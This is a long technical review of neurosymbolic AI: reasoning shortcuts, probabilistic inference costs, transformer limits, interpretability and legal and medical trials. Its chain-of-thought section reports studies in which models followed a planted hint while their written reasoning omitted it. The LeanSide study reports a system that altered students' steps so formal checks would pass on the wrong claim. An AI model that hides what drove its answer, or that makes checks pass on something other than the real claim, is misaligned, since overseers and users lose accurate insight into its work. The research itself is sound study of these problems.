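f(a) + f(b) = f(a + b)

for all digits a and b whose sum is at most 9. Setting both to 0 gives f(0) = 0, and adding 1 repeatedly gives f(d) = d × f(1). Since f(9) can't exceed 9, f(1) must be 0 or 1. There are therefore exactly two solutions, the intended one and the one with only zeros. If the training pictures show no digit above 4, a third solution doubles every digit. More varied pictures rule out the doubling but never the zeros. One labelled picture of any digit except 0 rules out both.

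The same problem can arise with text. Suppose a network labels sentences about cause and effect as "more", "less" or "no effect". For "Evaporation brings rain", the right label is "more", because more evaporation means more rain. Each training example has three sentences, which link A to B, B to C and A to C. The only feedback is that the third label must follow from the first two. The labels combine like 1, −1 and 0 in multiplication, so two "less" links make "more", and a "no effect" link breaks the chain. Labelling every sentence "no effect" satisfies this rule, because 0 × 0 = 0. If the network treats all sentences of one kind alike, there are four solutions:

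| Solution | Label for "more" sentences | Label for "less" sentences | Label for "no effect" sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | more | less | no effect |
| Shortcut: all "no effect" | no effect | no effect | no effect |
| Shortcut: all "more" | more | more | more |
| Shortcut: "less" becomes "more" | more | more | no effect |

One sentence labelled "less" rules out all three shortcuts. One labelled "more" rules out only the first, and one labelled "no effect" rules out only the second.

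A shortcut does no harm if people need only the final answers to the original task, but it can cause errors when they reuse the symbols for another task. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) describes a car that must stop for red lights and for pedestrians. Its network may label pedestrians as red lights, since the car should stop for both. If engineers put the same network in an ambulance that is allowed to cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance will then drive on when there are pedestrians in the road.

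### When labels are enough

Marconato and colleagues give a formula for counting shortcuts. Let g be a true combination of concepts, such as the digits in two pictures, and let β(g) be the answer that the rule derives from it. A relabelling α replaces g with another combination. It goes unnoticed if

β(α(g)) = β(g)

for every g in the training data. The number of shortcuts is the number of relabellings that pass this test, minus one for the intended labelling.

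The number of shortcuts depends on how the network reads its input. For example, a rule might return 1 if two handwritten bits differ and 0 if they match. If the network reads both bits together, 16 ways of labelling the four possible pairs give the right outputs. One of these is correct, and the other 15 are shortcuts. If the network applies the same classifier to each bit separately, the only shortcut is to swap 0 and 1.

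If the count is zero, any network that fits the labels perfectly has learned the intended concepts. This theorem assumes unlimited data, inputs that fully determine the concepts, and concepts that fully determine the answer. The system must also meet a condition on how it handles uncertainty, which standard probabilistic systems do.

With limited data, the guarantee is weaker. Marconato and colleagues present a 2023 result by Wang and colleagues for networks that process k parts of an input separately in the same way. The result requires that k copies of one concept never give the same answer as k copies of another. Sums meet this condition, since 3 + 3 differs from 4 + 4. The error rate on concepts is then at most proportional to the k-th root of the error rate on answers. For sums of two digits, a 1% error rate on the sums guarantees only that the error rate on the digits is at most 10%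 times a constant.

Developers can also check a set of rules for shortcuts before training. In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) use an answer-set solver to search for alternative meanings. They prove that deciding whether a set of rules is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete. This means that a shortcut is easy to verify once found, but confirming that there are none may require an exhaustive search.

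### More tasks, labelled concepts and human correction

Adding a second task can remove shortcuts because the symbols must then satisfy both rules. Marconato and colleagues use a training set of two examples, where pictures of 4 and 5 add up to 9 and pictures of 3 and 2 add up to 5. By my count, 60 ways of labelling the four pictures give the right sums.

Adding the question of whether the first digit is larger leaves 15 possible labellings. Adding the product instead of this comparison leaves four. Marconato and colleagues state that the product leaves only the intended labelling, but swapping 4 and 5 changes neither their sum nor their product. Using the sum, comparison and product together leaves only the intended labelling.

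Researchers who train systems to turn questions into programs met the same problem years earlier. Suppose a table shows that Ana won two races and that two races took place in Rome. A program that counts the races in Rome gives the right answer to "How many races did Ana win?" for the wrong reason, and is called spurious. Pasupat and Liang (2016), in *Inferring Logical Forms From Denotations*, generated fictitious tables and had crowd workers answer the same questions about them. Discarding programs whose answers differed from the workers' eliminated 92.1% of the spurious ones. *Weakly-supervised Semantic Parsing with Abstract Examples* (2017) applies this idea to true-or-false statements about pictures. Each statement comes with four pictures, and a program must give the right answer for all four, which lowers its chance of passing by luck from 1/2 to 1/16.

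Labelling some of the concepts directly is often the most effective remedy. In *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025), one labelled example per concept raised DeepProbLog's F1 score on the concepts from 4% to 96% in a digit task. The method assumes that examples of the same concept form a cluster inside the network. Direct labelling is less dependable on realistic images. In Marconato and colleagues' overview, none of the four remedies tested on a driving dataset, including direct labelling, prevented every shortcut. In the worst case, people would have to label every combination of concepts.

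Human correction takes less work if people know which symbols to check. Takemura and colleagues give an example with four unknown symbols that stand for the numbers 0 to 3. The rules require only that the first and fourth add up to 3, as do the second and third. Eight one-to-one assignments satisfy these rules, but two well-chosen questions are enough to identify the correct one. Learning that the first symbol is 0 leaves two assignments, and learning that the second is 1 leaves one. In larger systems, developers can train several networks to fit the same answers with different concepts, then ask people about the concepts on which the networks disagree.

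Extra background knowledge helps only if it separates the competing meanings, as *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) found in its experiments.

Most of this theory assumes a network that could learn any function and initially favors none. A pretrained language model already distinguishes "more" from "less", so it is unlikely to label every sentence "no effect", even though the rule permits it. Marconato and colleagues expect pretraining to work partly like direct labelling, but they warn that large models still misidentify some basic concepts. It is still unknown whether shortcuts in the strict sense affect these models.

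### Why exact probabilities are expensive

A probabilistic system has to calculate how likely a rule is to hold, given the network's uncertain symbols. The direct method goes through every assignment of true and false to the n statements involved and adds up the probabilities of those that satisfy the rule:

P(rule) = Σ p(w) φ(w)

The sum runs over all assignments w. The network gives assignment w the probability p(w), and φ(w) is 1 if w satisfies the rule and 0 if it doesn't. This calculation is called weighted model counting. The semantic loss for "Whitingham" was a small case, with eight assignments, of which three satisfied the rule. Each additional statement doubles the number:

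| Statements | Assignments |
|---|---|
| 3 | 8 |
| 10 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 |
| 30 | about 1.1 billion |
| 100 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

Even adding two digits takes 20 statements if each has a form such as "the first digit is 7".

Weighted model counting is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any logical formula. If each of the n statements in a formula has probability 1/2, the result is the number of solutions divided by 2ⁿ, so a fast method for weighted model counting would also count solutions quickly. No known method is fast for all formulas.

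Many individual rules are much easier. "At least one of these 30 statements is true" has more than a billion satisfying assignments. But if the statements are independent, its probability is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₃₀),

which takes about 30 multiplications. Compilation looks for such savings automatically. It rewrites a rule as a circuit of additions and multiplications, which a computer can evaluate again and again with new probabilities. The result remains exact, but preparing the circuit takes time and memory, and for some rules the circuit is exponentially large.

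Sampling avoids this by checking only some randomly chosen assignments, so the result is only approximate. It works badly when the rule rarely holds. If the satisfying assignments have a total probability of one in a million, a thousand samples will include none of them 99.9% of the time, and the network will get no useful signal.

Bounded approximation calculates a lower and an upper limit on a probability and narrows the gap until time runs out. The true value is certain to lie between the limits, but they may be too far apart to be useful. For example, a range of 0.40 to 0.55 doesn't show whether a rule is more likely to hold than not.

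Symbolic computation also takes up much of the running time in working systems. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2026) timed six systems in *REASON* and found that symbolic and probabilistic steps took between 35% and 64% of the running time. The share was lowest for LINC, the solver pipeline that votes over several translations, but it rose to 65.5% with a smaller language model. In AlphaGeometry, which proves geometry theorems, the symbolic part accounted for 63.8% of the time but only 19.3% of the arithmetic. Graphics processors are built for large, regular calculations, and symbolic search is irregular. Wan and colleagues designed a chip for such work and report that it is 12 to 50 times faster, so part of the running time is due to current hardware.

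### The dispute over independence

Many probabilistic systems assume that statements are independent given the input. For n statements, the network then has to predict only n probabilities instead of one for each of the 2ⁿ possible assignments of true and false. *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2024) argues that the assumption makes networks overconfident.

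Consider the sentence "The lawyer met the judge after she resigned", with the rule that exactly one of them resigned. Let p be the probability that the lawyer resigned and q the probability that the judge did. Under independence, the rule holds with probability

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p).

If the network is undecided and sets both probabilities to 0.5, the rule holds with a probability of only 0.5, because the other half goes to cases in which both people resigned or neither did. The rule holds with probability 1 only if one person's probability is 1 and the other's is 0. Training on the rule therefore pushes the network to choose a reading, although the sentence gives no evidence for either.

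Van Krieken and colleagues prove that, in general, a model that treats statements as independent can satisfy a rule with certainty only if it takes enough of them as definitely true or false to guarantee the rule. In their example, a traffic light can't be red and green at once, so the model has to rule out one of the colours.

Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires (2025), in *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, blame the loss function instead. They point out that van Krieken and colleagues used only examples that satisfy the rule, while the full loss also covers examples that break it. They represented each light by a handwritten 0 or 1 and trained networks that assume independence on both kinds of example. The bias did not appear in these networks, but it did appear in a network without that assumption, which gave one probability to each of the four combinations. That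 network gave most of the probability to one permitted combination, regardless of which permitted combination the pictures showed.

The experiment is compatible with the theorem. Its pictures show which lights are on, so a well-trained network has no real ambiguity to express. But the sentence about the lawyer is ambiguous, and examples that break the rule don't change what an independent model can represent. The experiment shows that independence need not cause arbitrary choices when the input is clear.

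Designers can also avoid the assumption. Marra and colleagues stress that it is a modelling choice and that DeepProbLog can express dependent concepts through shared causes. In the example, one variable for who resigned, with the values "lawyer" and "judge", can give each reading a probability of 0.5 without breaking the rule. Another option is to average several networks that have learned different readings, which takes more computation.

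### The symbolic part need not be differentiable

Training by gradient descent requires knowing how a small change in each of the network's weights would change the error. According to Marra and colleagues, it is a common misconception in the field that the symbolic component must therefore be differentiable too, meaning that its output changes smoothly with its input.

Digit addition shows why. Let p(i) be the probability that the first picture shows i, and q(j) the probability that the second shows j. The probability that the sum is 8 is

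p(0)q(8) + p(1)q(7) + … + p(8)q(0).

If p(3) increases slightly, the total increases by q(5) times that amount. Ordinary addition only determines which pairs belong in the formula, so there is no need to differentiate the addition itself.

Other methods don't need such a formula. In abductive learning, a solver looks for symbols that agree with the known answer and are close to the network's guess. If the network reads 3 and 6 but the sum is 8, the solver might return 3 and 5, and the network then trains on these as if they were labels. They can be wrong, since 2 and 6 would fit equally well. Another method estimates a gradient by running the solver several times on slightly altered inputs and comparing the results. It works with any solver, but the extra runs add computation and the gradient is only approximate. Reinforcement learning needs only a score for the result, and Sun and Meel used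 it to train a language model to work with ordinary solvers.

### What transformers can compute

Marcus argued that reliable reasoning needs an explicit symbolic component. Theorems show that a transformer can't solve some simple problems if it answers immediately, without writing out intermediate steps. This might seem to support his argument.

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, however long its input is. In the central result, from 2023, William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a single pass can compute only functions in a class called TC⁰ if the transformer's numerical precision grows only slowly with the length of the input. These are the functions that fixed-depth circuits can compute with gates that test whether enough of their inputs are on.

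Suppose a text describes a long series of swaps among five cups, and the task is to say where the ball ends up. If a standard conjecture in complexity theory holds, this problem is outside TC⁰, and no single transformer of this kind could solve it in one pass for texts of every length.

Writing out the steps removes this limit. The model can write down the ball's position after each swap, so each step depends only on the last position and the next swap. Merrill and Sabharwal later showed that a number of steps proportional to the input's length is enough for every problem that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can solve, including the cups. If the number of steps can grow as a polynomial in the input's length, idealised transformers can solve exactly the problems that conventional programs solve in polynomial time. Steps add little if their number grows only with the logarithm of the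 length.

These theorems show that some problems need more than a single pass, but the model can carry out the extra steps itself, so the theorems don't show that an external symbolic component is necessary. Some problems, such as large logic puzzles, may take exponential time even with a solver, though good solvers are fast on many practical cases.

Broader impossibility results don't strengthen the case for neurosymbolic methods. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, list all possible language models and define a function that differs from the first model's answer on the first input, from the second's on the second, and so on. Every model is therefore wrong about at least one input. They also note that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. Both arguments apply to any computer program,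 including a language model joined to a solver.

The better argument for using a solver is its reliability and speed. Small error rates add up over many steps, as they do over long lists of constraints. If errors are independent, a model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time completes 1,000 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time. A correctly written solver doesn't make random errors, and it can perform millions of steps in the time a language model takes to write a few sentences.

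The theorems also don't establish what a trained transformer will do, because proving that suitable weights exist doesn't show that training will find them. The limit on single passes applies to inputs of unlimited length, but every deployed model has a maximum input length. A large enough network could in principle handle the cups problem up to that maximum. The theorem doesn't give the length at which a particular model will start to fail, so developers have to find it by testing the model on longer and longer inputs.

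## Tests of interpretability

A transformer can solve more problems when it writes out its steps, and people can read those steps. A solver produces a proof, which people can also read. Advocates of neurosymbolic methods consider the proof a better explanation, but "interpretable" can mean three different things, and a claim about each needs its own evidence.

The most modest claim of interpretability is that a person can read the symbolic steps. Researchers can test this by asking people to restate a step or predict what follows from it. The results depend on the reader and the length of the proof. Marra and colleagues regard neurosymbolic models as interpretable by design when the symbolic reasoning has limited complexity and the symbols have the same meanings in the neural and symbolic components.

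A stronger claim is that the steps caused the answer. Testing it requires changing a step and checking whether the answer changes as the new step implies.

Users probably care most about whether reading the steps helps them judge or correct the answer. To test this, researchers would need to show people right and wrong answers, with and without the steps, and count how many of each they accept. Even readable steps that caused the answer could be too tedious to check, or could persuade people to accept a mistake.

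### What a proof leaves unexplained

Suppose a shop refunds any item that a customer returns within 30 days, unless the customer damaged it. Ana writes: "I bought this lamp last week. The base cracked when the courier dropped it." A language model turns the policy and the message into formulas, in which ¬ means "not":

∀x (InTime(x) ∧ ¬CustomerDamaged(x) → Refund(x))

∀x (CustomerDamaged(x) → ¬Refund(x))

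InTime(lamp)

CustomerDamaged(lamp)

From the second rule and the last fact, the solver derives ¬Refund(lamp), and the shop refuses the refund.

This proof is short and readable, and its steps caused the refusal. If someone replaces the last fact with ¬CustomerDamaged(lamp), the solver derives Refund(lamp) instead. But the original fact is false, because the courier dropped the lamp, and the proof does not show why the model wrote it. The model may have associated "cracked" with careless customers, or it may have misread who dropped the lamp. To find out, an engineer would have to vary the message, for example by replacing "cracked" with "broke", and see when the symbol changes.

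A reviewer will probably notice the mistake when reading Ana's message next to the formulas, but can't detect it from the proof alone. According to Marra and colleagues, users who correct such a symbol could also help fine-tune the network so that it doesn't repeat the error.

### Does a chain of thought match what drives the answer?

Most people find a chain of thought easier to read than formulas, but the model's answer may not depend on it. The best-known tests of this dependence put a hint in the prompt, such as a remark that an expert favours answer B. Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) found that models often followed the hint without mentioning it in their reasoning.

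*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes this failure as a shortcut from the prompt to the answer. It distinguishes three properties of written reasoning. Reasoning is sufficient if it determines the answer, complete if it captures everything in the prompt that affects the answer, and necessary if changing it changes the answer. Reasoning that omits a hint that affected the answer is therefore incomplete, even if it sounds sensible.

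On easy tasks, a model's answers may depend very little on its individual reasoning steps. In a test from *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 classified the sentiment of 100 short texts. Its necessity score, which reflects this dependence, was 14.1%. Asking the model to explain why each step was necessary produced more steps but raised the score only to 15.4%. Another prompt raised the score from 11.9% to 20.6%, but accuracy fell from 95% to 76%. Scott Emmons and colleagues found in 2025 that reasoning tends to be more faithful when a model can't do the task without it.

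Changing a step can also give ambiguous results. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) points out that the answer may change because the model has reread a text that is now inconsistent. If the answer stays the same, the information may have reached it through the network's internal states instead of the written step. A more informative test changes a step so that it implies a particular new answer. If a model writes that three lamps cost 60 euros and delivery costs 5, changing 60 to 50 should change the total from 65 to 55. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) uses a symbolic program to calculate the new answer, with a harmless edit as a control. *Bypassing the Rationale* (2026) describes a method that replaces the network's internal states at the written reasoning with states from a run without reasoning, then measures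 how much less likely the answer becomes.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, used mathematics problems to test whether readers can tell from the text of a model's solution which steps mattered. They had a model finish its solution 50 times from just before each step and 50 times from just after it. A step's "advantage" is the difference in how often the model reached its original answer. In one solution, two steps began by raising the possibility of an error. One had no effect, while the other raised the probability of the original answer from about 52% to 94%.

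Few steps had much effect. In solutions by the smallest model, without its extended reasoning mode, only about 2% of steps changed the probability by more than ten percentage points. Du and colleagues then trained other language models as judges to identify these steps from the text. Of the steps the judges ranked highest, 55–60% were influential when the final answer was wrong, but only 8–16% were when it was right. Even a perfect judge would score only about 60–70%, because the measurements are noisy.

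Du and colleagues used the same method to test how a hint affects reasoning. They gave a small model 100 stories in which most readers had judged the author to be in the wrong, and added a hint that the author was not in the wrong. The model's agreement with the hinted answer rose from 37% to 95%. The share of responses with at least one influential step fell from 58% to 15%, so the hint had usually determined the answer before the model wrote anything.

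These results come from models with at most 8 billion weights, and the judges were models too, so people might do better or worse. A step can also be necessary and still have no advantage. If a model always works out the same subtotal, for example, resampling will produce it again. The study is therefore stronger evidence that people can't judge a step's importance from its wording than that the steps have no effect on the answer.

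### When symbolic steps determine the answer

A solver receives only the formulas, so they contain everything it uses to reach the answer, and anyone can calculate how changing a formula would affect that answer. This is an advantage over chain of thought, but it disappears when a pipeline falls back on chain of thought or the program prints the model's answer. A hint can also take effect earlier, by changing how the model translates the text. If a hint suggests that the shop will refuse Ana's refund, the model might be more likely to write CustomerDamaged(lamp), and the proof wouldn't show the hint's influence. *Lie to Me* (2026) notes that symbolic translation avoids the faithfulness problem only for structured tasks, because open-ended reasoning often can't be translated.

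The step-by-step method of Canoğlu and Qara gives a weaker guarantee, because it returns the model's own "true" or "false" unchanged. Canoğlu and Qara don't assume that the validated steps explain the model's internal reasoning, but readers can still use them to judge how far to trust the answer. The table compares the accuracy of the model's answers, in per cent, when the prover validated only some of the steps and when it validated all of them.

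| Benchmark | Some steps validated | All steps validated |
|---|---|---|
| FOLIO | 78.5 | 87.4 |
| ProofWriter | 65.5 | 91.3 |
| ProverQA | 57.1 | 65.3 |

A user can get this signal without knowing the right answers. It is useful on ProofWriter, but on ProverQA about a third of the answers whose steps all passed were still wrong. Many proofs on ProverQA stopped too soon, and such a proof can consist entirely of valid steps.

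A failed check doesn't always mean that a step is wrong. The prover rejected 2.8% of the steps that applied a single "if … then" rule, but 21.5–28.7% of those that combined several inferences or restated something in other words. Such steps are harder to formalise and may be more common in difficult problems, so failed checks may partly reflect how difficult a problem is. If so, they are still just as useful as a warning, but they are weak evidence about what caused the answer.

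### Building readable checkpoints into a model

In *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, Yang (2026) argues that designers should build readable steps into the computation itself. A model has "generative interpretability" if its computation passes through several intermediate states that people can understand without extra tools, and changing one of these states necessarily affects what follows. In Yang's example, a customer-service system works out a refund, and a person or program can check and correct the amount before the system acts on it.

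Yang considers one checkpoint too few to trace an error to its source, but also argues against making every part of a network readable. Networks seem to represent far more concepts than they have dimensions, by giving concepts directions that overlap slightly. Forcing each direction to stand for a single concept would drastically reduce how many concepts a network of a given size could hold. Leaving the parts between checkpoints unreadable preserves this capacity.

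This is a plausible design argument, but Yang reports no experiments and does not measure how much the checkpoints would reduce accuracy. Yang concedes that most existing neurosymbolic models have a small neural component and work only in one domain, and that nobody has built a symbolic vocabulary broad enough for a general language model. The checkpoints would also have the same limitation as the proof about Ana's lamp. An opaque network would still fill them in, so a reviewer could correct a wrong value without learning where it came from.

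### Symbolic structure inside neural networks

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, asked whether ordinary networks store information in a symbolic form that nobody designed into them.

A simple way to represent a sentence is to add up the vectors for its words, but then "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" get the same result. A tensor product representation avoids this by combining each word, called a filler, with its position in the structure, called a role:

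W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

Here fᵢ is the vector for a filler and rᵢ the vector for its role. The sign ⊗ means multiplying every number in one vector by every number in the other, which gives a grid of numbers. Suppose "cats" is (2, 1), "dogs" is (1, 3), the subject role is (1, 0) and the object role is (0, 1). If we leave out the verb, "cats chase dogs" gives a grid with the columns (2, 1) and (1, 3). The columns swap for "dogs chase cats", so the grid preserves who chases whom. W and b then scale and mix these numbers, so the structure can be present even if no single number stands for the subject.

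The method for finding such structure, called DISCOVER, has three steps:

1. The researchers propose a set of roles, such as "subject noun" and "adjective describing the object".
2. They train the vectors, W and b so that the formula's output is as close as possible to the network's internal states.
3. They replace the network's states with the formula's output and check whether the rest of the network still gives the right answer.

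McCoy and colleagues applied all three steps to GPT-OSS-20b, an open language model from OpenAI, on short arithmetic problems, syllogisms, small Python programs and three kinds of English sentence rewriting, such as turning sentences into the passive. They replaced the model's states for the varying parts of each input in all 25 layers. With roles designed for each task, accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the unmodified model's. A formula that recorded which words were present but not their positions did worse.

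To check that the model actually uses this structure, McCoy and colleagues also edited it. They subtracted the formula's vector for one filler in one role, added the vector for another, and checked whether the model behaved as if the input had changed. In "The economists stopped the polite tourists", for example, they moved "polite" to the economists. These are some of the success rates:

| Edit | Success (%) |
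|---|---|
| Change a number in an arithmetic problem | 97.8 |
| Swap two numbers | 97.8 |
| Move a letter from one list to another in a program | 95.0 |
| Move an adjective from the object to the subject | 98.0 |
| Move a prepositional phrase from the object to the subject | 89.2 |

The average across 31 types of edit was 90.3%. Editing the states for a word was usually enough to change which word appeared. Changing a word's role also required editing the states for other words, so the model seems to store structure across the whole sentence.

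Both sides of the debate about symbols can cite this result as support. Someone who agrees with Marcus can say that networks handle symbolic tasks by developing symbols, so symbols were necessary. Someone who agrees with Bengio can reply that the networks learned the symbols without anyone building them in. McCoy and colleagues take the middle position that networks come close to being symbol systems but don't quite become them. They point out that the edits usually worked, but not always.

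McCoy and colleagues also cite an experiment in which a separate network reconstructed sentences from GPT-OSS's internal state at the final full stop. The network got 71% of sentences exactly right from the model's own states and 96% from the formula's version of those states. The researchers conclude that the formula is a cleaner version of a structure that the model implements imperfectly. But the formula receives the correct words and positions as input, so it may also restore details that the model had lost.

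The study has other limitations. The researchers chose the roles, and a formula can succeed even if those roles are more detailed than the ones the network uses. They tested only one language model on the four domains, with short inputs built from templates. DISCOVER describes the form in which a network stores information, but not how the network produces or processes it. For example, it could show that GPT-OSS had stored the courier as the subject of "dropped", but not why the model then wrote that Ana had damaged the lamp.

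The results also don't show that networks handle new combinations reliably. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge networks' many failures on tests such as COGS, and suggest that networks may form structured representations only for combinations that appeared in training. If so, an explicit symbolic component could still help with new combinations.

### Studies with human users

A brief search in December 2026 found only two relevant studies with human users, both about mathematics. There may be others, but few studies appear to have tested whether symbolic steps help people judge or correct a system's answers to language tasks.

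In *LeanSide*, Guo, Kothari and colleagues (2026) watched 23 students write proofs for a linear algebra course. LeanSide translates each step of a student's proof into Lean, checks it and shows the student a plain-English version of what it checked. Verified steps turn green. Experts found that the system had mistranslated 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones. The error rate was higher for incorrect steps partly because the system sometimes corrected a student's mistake to get the Lean code to compile.

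The students were fairly good at noticing mistranslations, agreeing with the experts on 83% of the mistranslated steps and 87% of the faithful ones. Sometimes the repair alerted them to their own mistake, because the English version differed from what they had written. But Guo and colleagues describe three cases in which students missed a mistranslation, usually because Lean had verified the wrong claim and the step had turned green. Students looked first at the steps with error messages, so they could overlook a valid proof of the wrong statement.

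The formal code was much less helpful than the English version. After a short introduction to Lean, 20 of the 23 students said that reading the code gave them no further information they needed. The other three found the comments useful, but these were also in English. Many students liked knowing that the code existed, but their confidence rose mainly when they compared each step with what they had meant. These readers could barely read the formal steps, and the benefit depended on a language model translating them back into English. The study had no control group, so it doesn't show whether LeanSide helped more than an ordinary chatbot would have.

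*Explorable Proofs* (Kambhamettu, Crichton and colleagues, 2026) compared interactive proofs with written proofs accompanied by the Gemini chatbot. Sixteen computer science students each studied a different pair of theorems in each format. The interactive proofs were built on Lean proofs, which let students try their own numbers, see each step worked out and trace which steps depended on which. Students averaged 2.59 out of 3 on comprehension questions with the interactive proofs and 1.67 with the written proofs and chatbot. They did no better with the interactive proofs at putting scrambled proof steps back in order.

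The students rated the worked examples and the slider for trying different values as the most useful features, so the gain may have come more from concrete numbers than from seeing the logical structure. The study shows that formal steps can help people understand a sound argument. Because all the proofs were correct, it does not show whether those steps help people catch a faulty one.

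## Trials on legal and medical text and the question of transfer

Most of the experiments described so far used short problems that researchers wrote or generated for the purpose. Laws, insurance policies and clinical guidelines are much harder to formalise, but they look like a natural next step for neurosymbolic methods because they consist largely of rules, and mistakes in applying those rules are serious.

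Suppose a travel policy covers emergency treatment abroad "except as stated in section 7", and section 7 excludes injuries from "hazardous activities". A customer's letter mentions skiing in the first paragraph and, much later, that the slope was closed. To decide the claim, a system must follow a cross-reference, apply an exception, combine facts from different parts of the letter and judge whether skiing on a closed slope is hazardous. Problems in logic benchmarks such as ProofWriter involve almost none of these steps.

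These difficulties are common in practice. Statutes typically state a general rule and then add exceptions, and the legal programming language Catala has this pattern built in. *Closing the Loop* (2026) reports that work with Catala exposed an error in the official software for French family benefits. A health insurance plan may put its clause on insulin pump coverage under medical equipment, far from the section on diabetes. *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines* (2026) points out that guidelines for patients with several illnesses often conflict only where their conditional exclusions overlap.

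### Two meanings of transfer

A claim that an approach transfers to a new field can mean two things. In method transfer, developers keep the design but rebuild the system with new rules, vocabulary and prompts. In system transfer, they use the finished system in the new field without changing its code, prompts or examples, though it may read the new field's documents, such as the German laws it has to apply. Only system transfer saves experts the work of rebuilding the system, though method transfer does show that the design is sound.

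### How CPUNeSy checks premises

A solver can't detect false premises, so *CPUNeSy* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that controls which premises a language model can give the solver.

In one of their test questions, about Chinese contract law, Chen and Zhou sign a subscription form in which they agree to conclude a service contract within thirty days. At the deadline, Chen refuses without cause. Can Zhou claim damages for breach of a preliminary contract? The system works as follows:

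1. The language model lists the facts of the story. Here, the two signed a subscription form, it commits them to a future contract, the parties and subject are clear, and Chen refuses to conclude that contract.
2. The model reads the story a second time, independently, and lists the facts again.
3. In some tasks, a further call to the model compares each fact that contributed to the answer with the source text. If the text doesn't support the fact, the system declines to answer.
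4. The solver applies stored legal rules to each list. The first three facts make the form a preliminary contract, the refusal breaches the duty to conclude the main contract, and so Zhou may claim damages.
5. If both lists lead to the same answer, the system returns it. Otherwise, it declines.

In the first step, the model may output only basic facts that no rule can derive. It isn't allowed to write that the form is a preliminary contract, because that conclusion has to come from a rule. In the main trials, this restriction was only an instruction in the prompt. Li and colleagues later tested an enforced version on recorded data, and it rejected all 120 conclusions they inserted as facts. The restriction can't stop the model from getting a basic fact wrong, such as whether Chen refused.

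### What the solver and the checks each contributed

The legal test had 240 generated questions that needed two to four steps. In half of them, one step was missing, so the conclusion didn't follow. The table gives accuracy in per cent, counting declined questions as errors.

| Method | All questions | Questions with a missing link |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, chain of thought | 84.6 | 69.2 |
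| Same, with the relevant rules in the prompt | 87.9 | 75.8 |
| Solver, one reading of the story | 98.8 | 99.2 |
| Solver, two readings that must agree | 97.1 | 98.3 |

The solver accounts for the whole gain in accuracy. Requiring a second reading removed the last two wrong answers but raised the number of declined questions from one to seven. The solver also had the relevant rules from the start, much as MIRAGE had the grammar of SCAN.

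The abstract lists gains of up to 35.0 points on multi-step questions in law and mathematics. The 35.0-point gain was in mathematics, where the task was to decide whether one result follows from others through the recorded dependencies of a proof library. CPUNeSy scored 95.5% on this task, and the best language model without a solver scored 60.5%. In law, the full system led by 9.2 points.

Li and colleagues also used two public benchmarks with more realistic text. ContractNLI asks whether a statement follows from a contract. In MedCalc-Bench Verified, the model extracts values from a patient note, and one of 55 medical calculators computes the result. The calculators were always right when given the right values, so the errors came from the extraction. The table shows the effect of an added check for two language models. In the contract rows, the two readings already had to agree, and the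 added check compares facts with the source. In the medical rows, the added check is a second reading.

| Task and model | Check added | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts, DeepSeek | No | 1,533 | 252 | 306 |
| Contracts, DeepSeek | Yes | 1,482 | 189 | 420 |
| Contracts, Seed | No | 858 | 128 | 51 |
| Contracts, Seed | Yes | 844 | 120 | 73 |
| Medical, DeepSeek | No | 824 | 88 | 188 |
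| Medical, DeepSeek | Yes | 698 | 35 | 367 |
| Medical, Seed | No | 866 | 103 | 131 |
| Medical, Seed | Yes | 797 | 61 | 242 |

Checking facts against the contract removed a quarter of DeepSeek's remaining wrong answers, but nearly half of the answers it withheld were right. For Seed, most of the withheld answers were right. Coverage, the share of questions that the system answers, fell from 85% to 80% for DeepSeek and from 95% to 93% for Seed. These figures include answers saying that the contract doesn't settle the question, which carry no certificate. Certified answers alone cover only 47% of the questions for DeepSeek and 57% for Seed, and about 12–13% of them are wrong, which is no better than the error rate of the uncertified answers.

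The solver had raised accuracy on the generated legal questions, but it did not on these benchmarks. With DeepSeek, the full system answered 70.9% of all contract questions correctly, compared with 79.9% for chain of thought. On the medical questions, it scored 63.5%, compared with 85.5% for the same model with the formulas in its prompt.

Li and colleagues got better results on medical questions by using the model's own answer whenever the system declined to give one. These fallback answers were right about 80% of the time and raised overall accuracy to 90.4% for DeepSeek and 90.1% for Seed, 4.9 and 13.9 points higher than the models achieved with the formulas alone. But the fallback answers have no certificate, so they don't help a user who needs one.

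Whether a check is worthwhile depends on what mistakes cost. Suppose it withholds W wrong answers and R right ones, a wrong answer costs w, and a declined question costs d. Leaving aside the cost of computation, the check pays if

w / d > (W + R) / W.

For DeepSeek on contracts, W is 63 and R is 51, so a wrong answer has to be at least 1.8 times as bad as a declined question. For Seed, it has to be at least 2.75 times as bad.

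### Why more votes can't remove a shared error

Voting reduces random errors. If a model misreads 10% of stories at random, two independent readings will both be wrong only 1% of the time, so requiring them to agree catches most of these errors. But voting can't catch a mistake the model makes every time, such as taking "subscription form" to mean an order for a magazine, because all the readings will agree on it. If such mistakes affect 5% of questions, the error rate can't fall below about 5%, however many votes the system takes.

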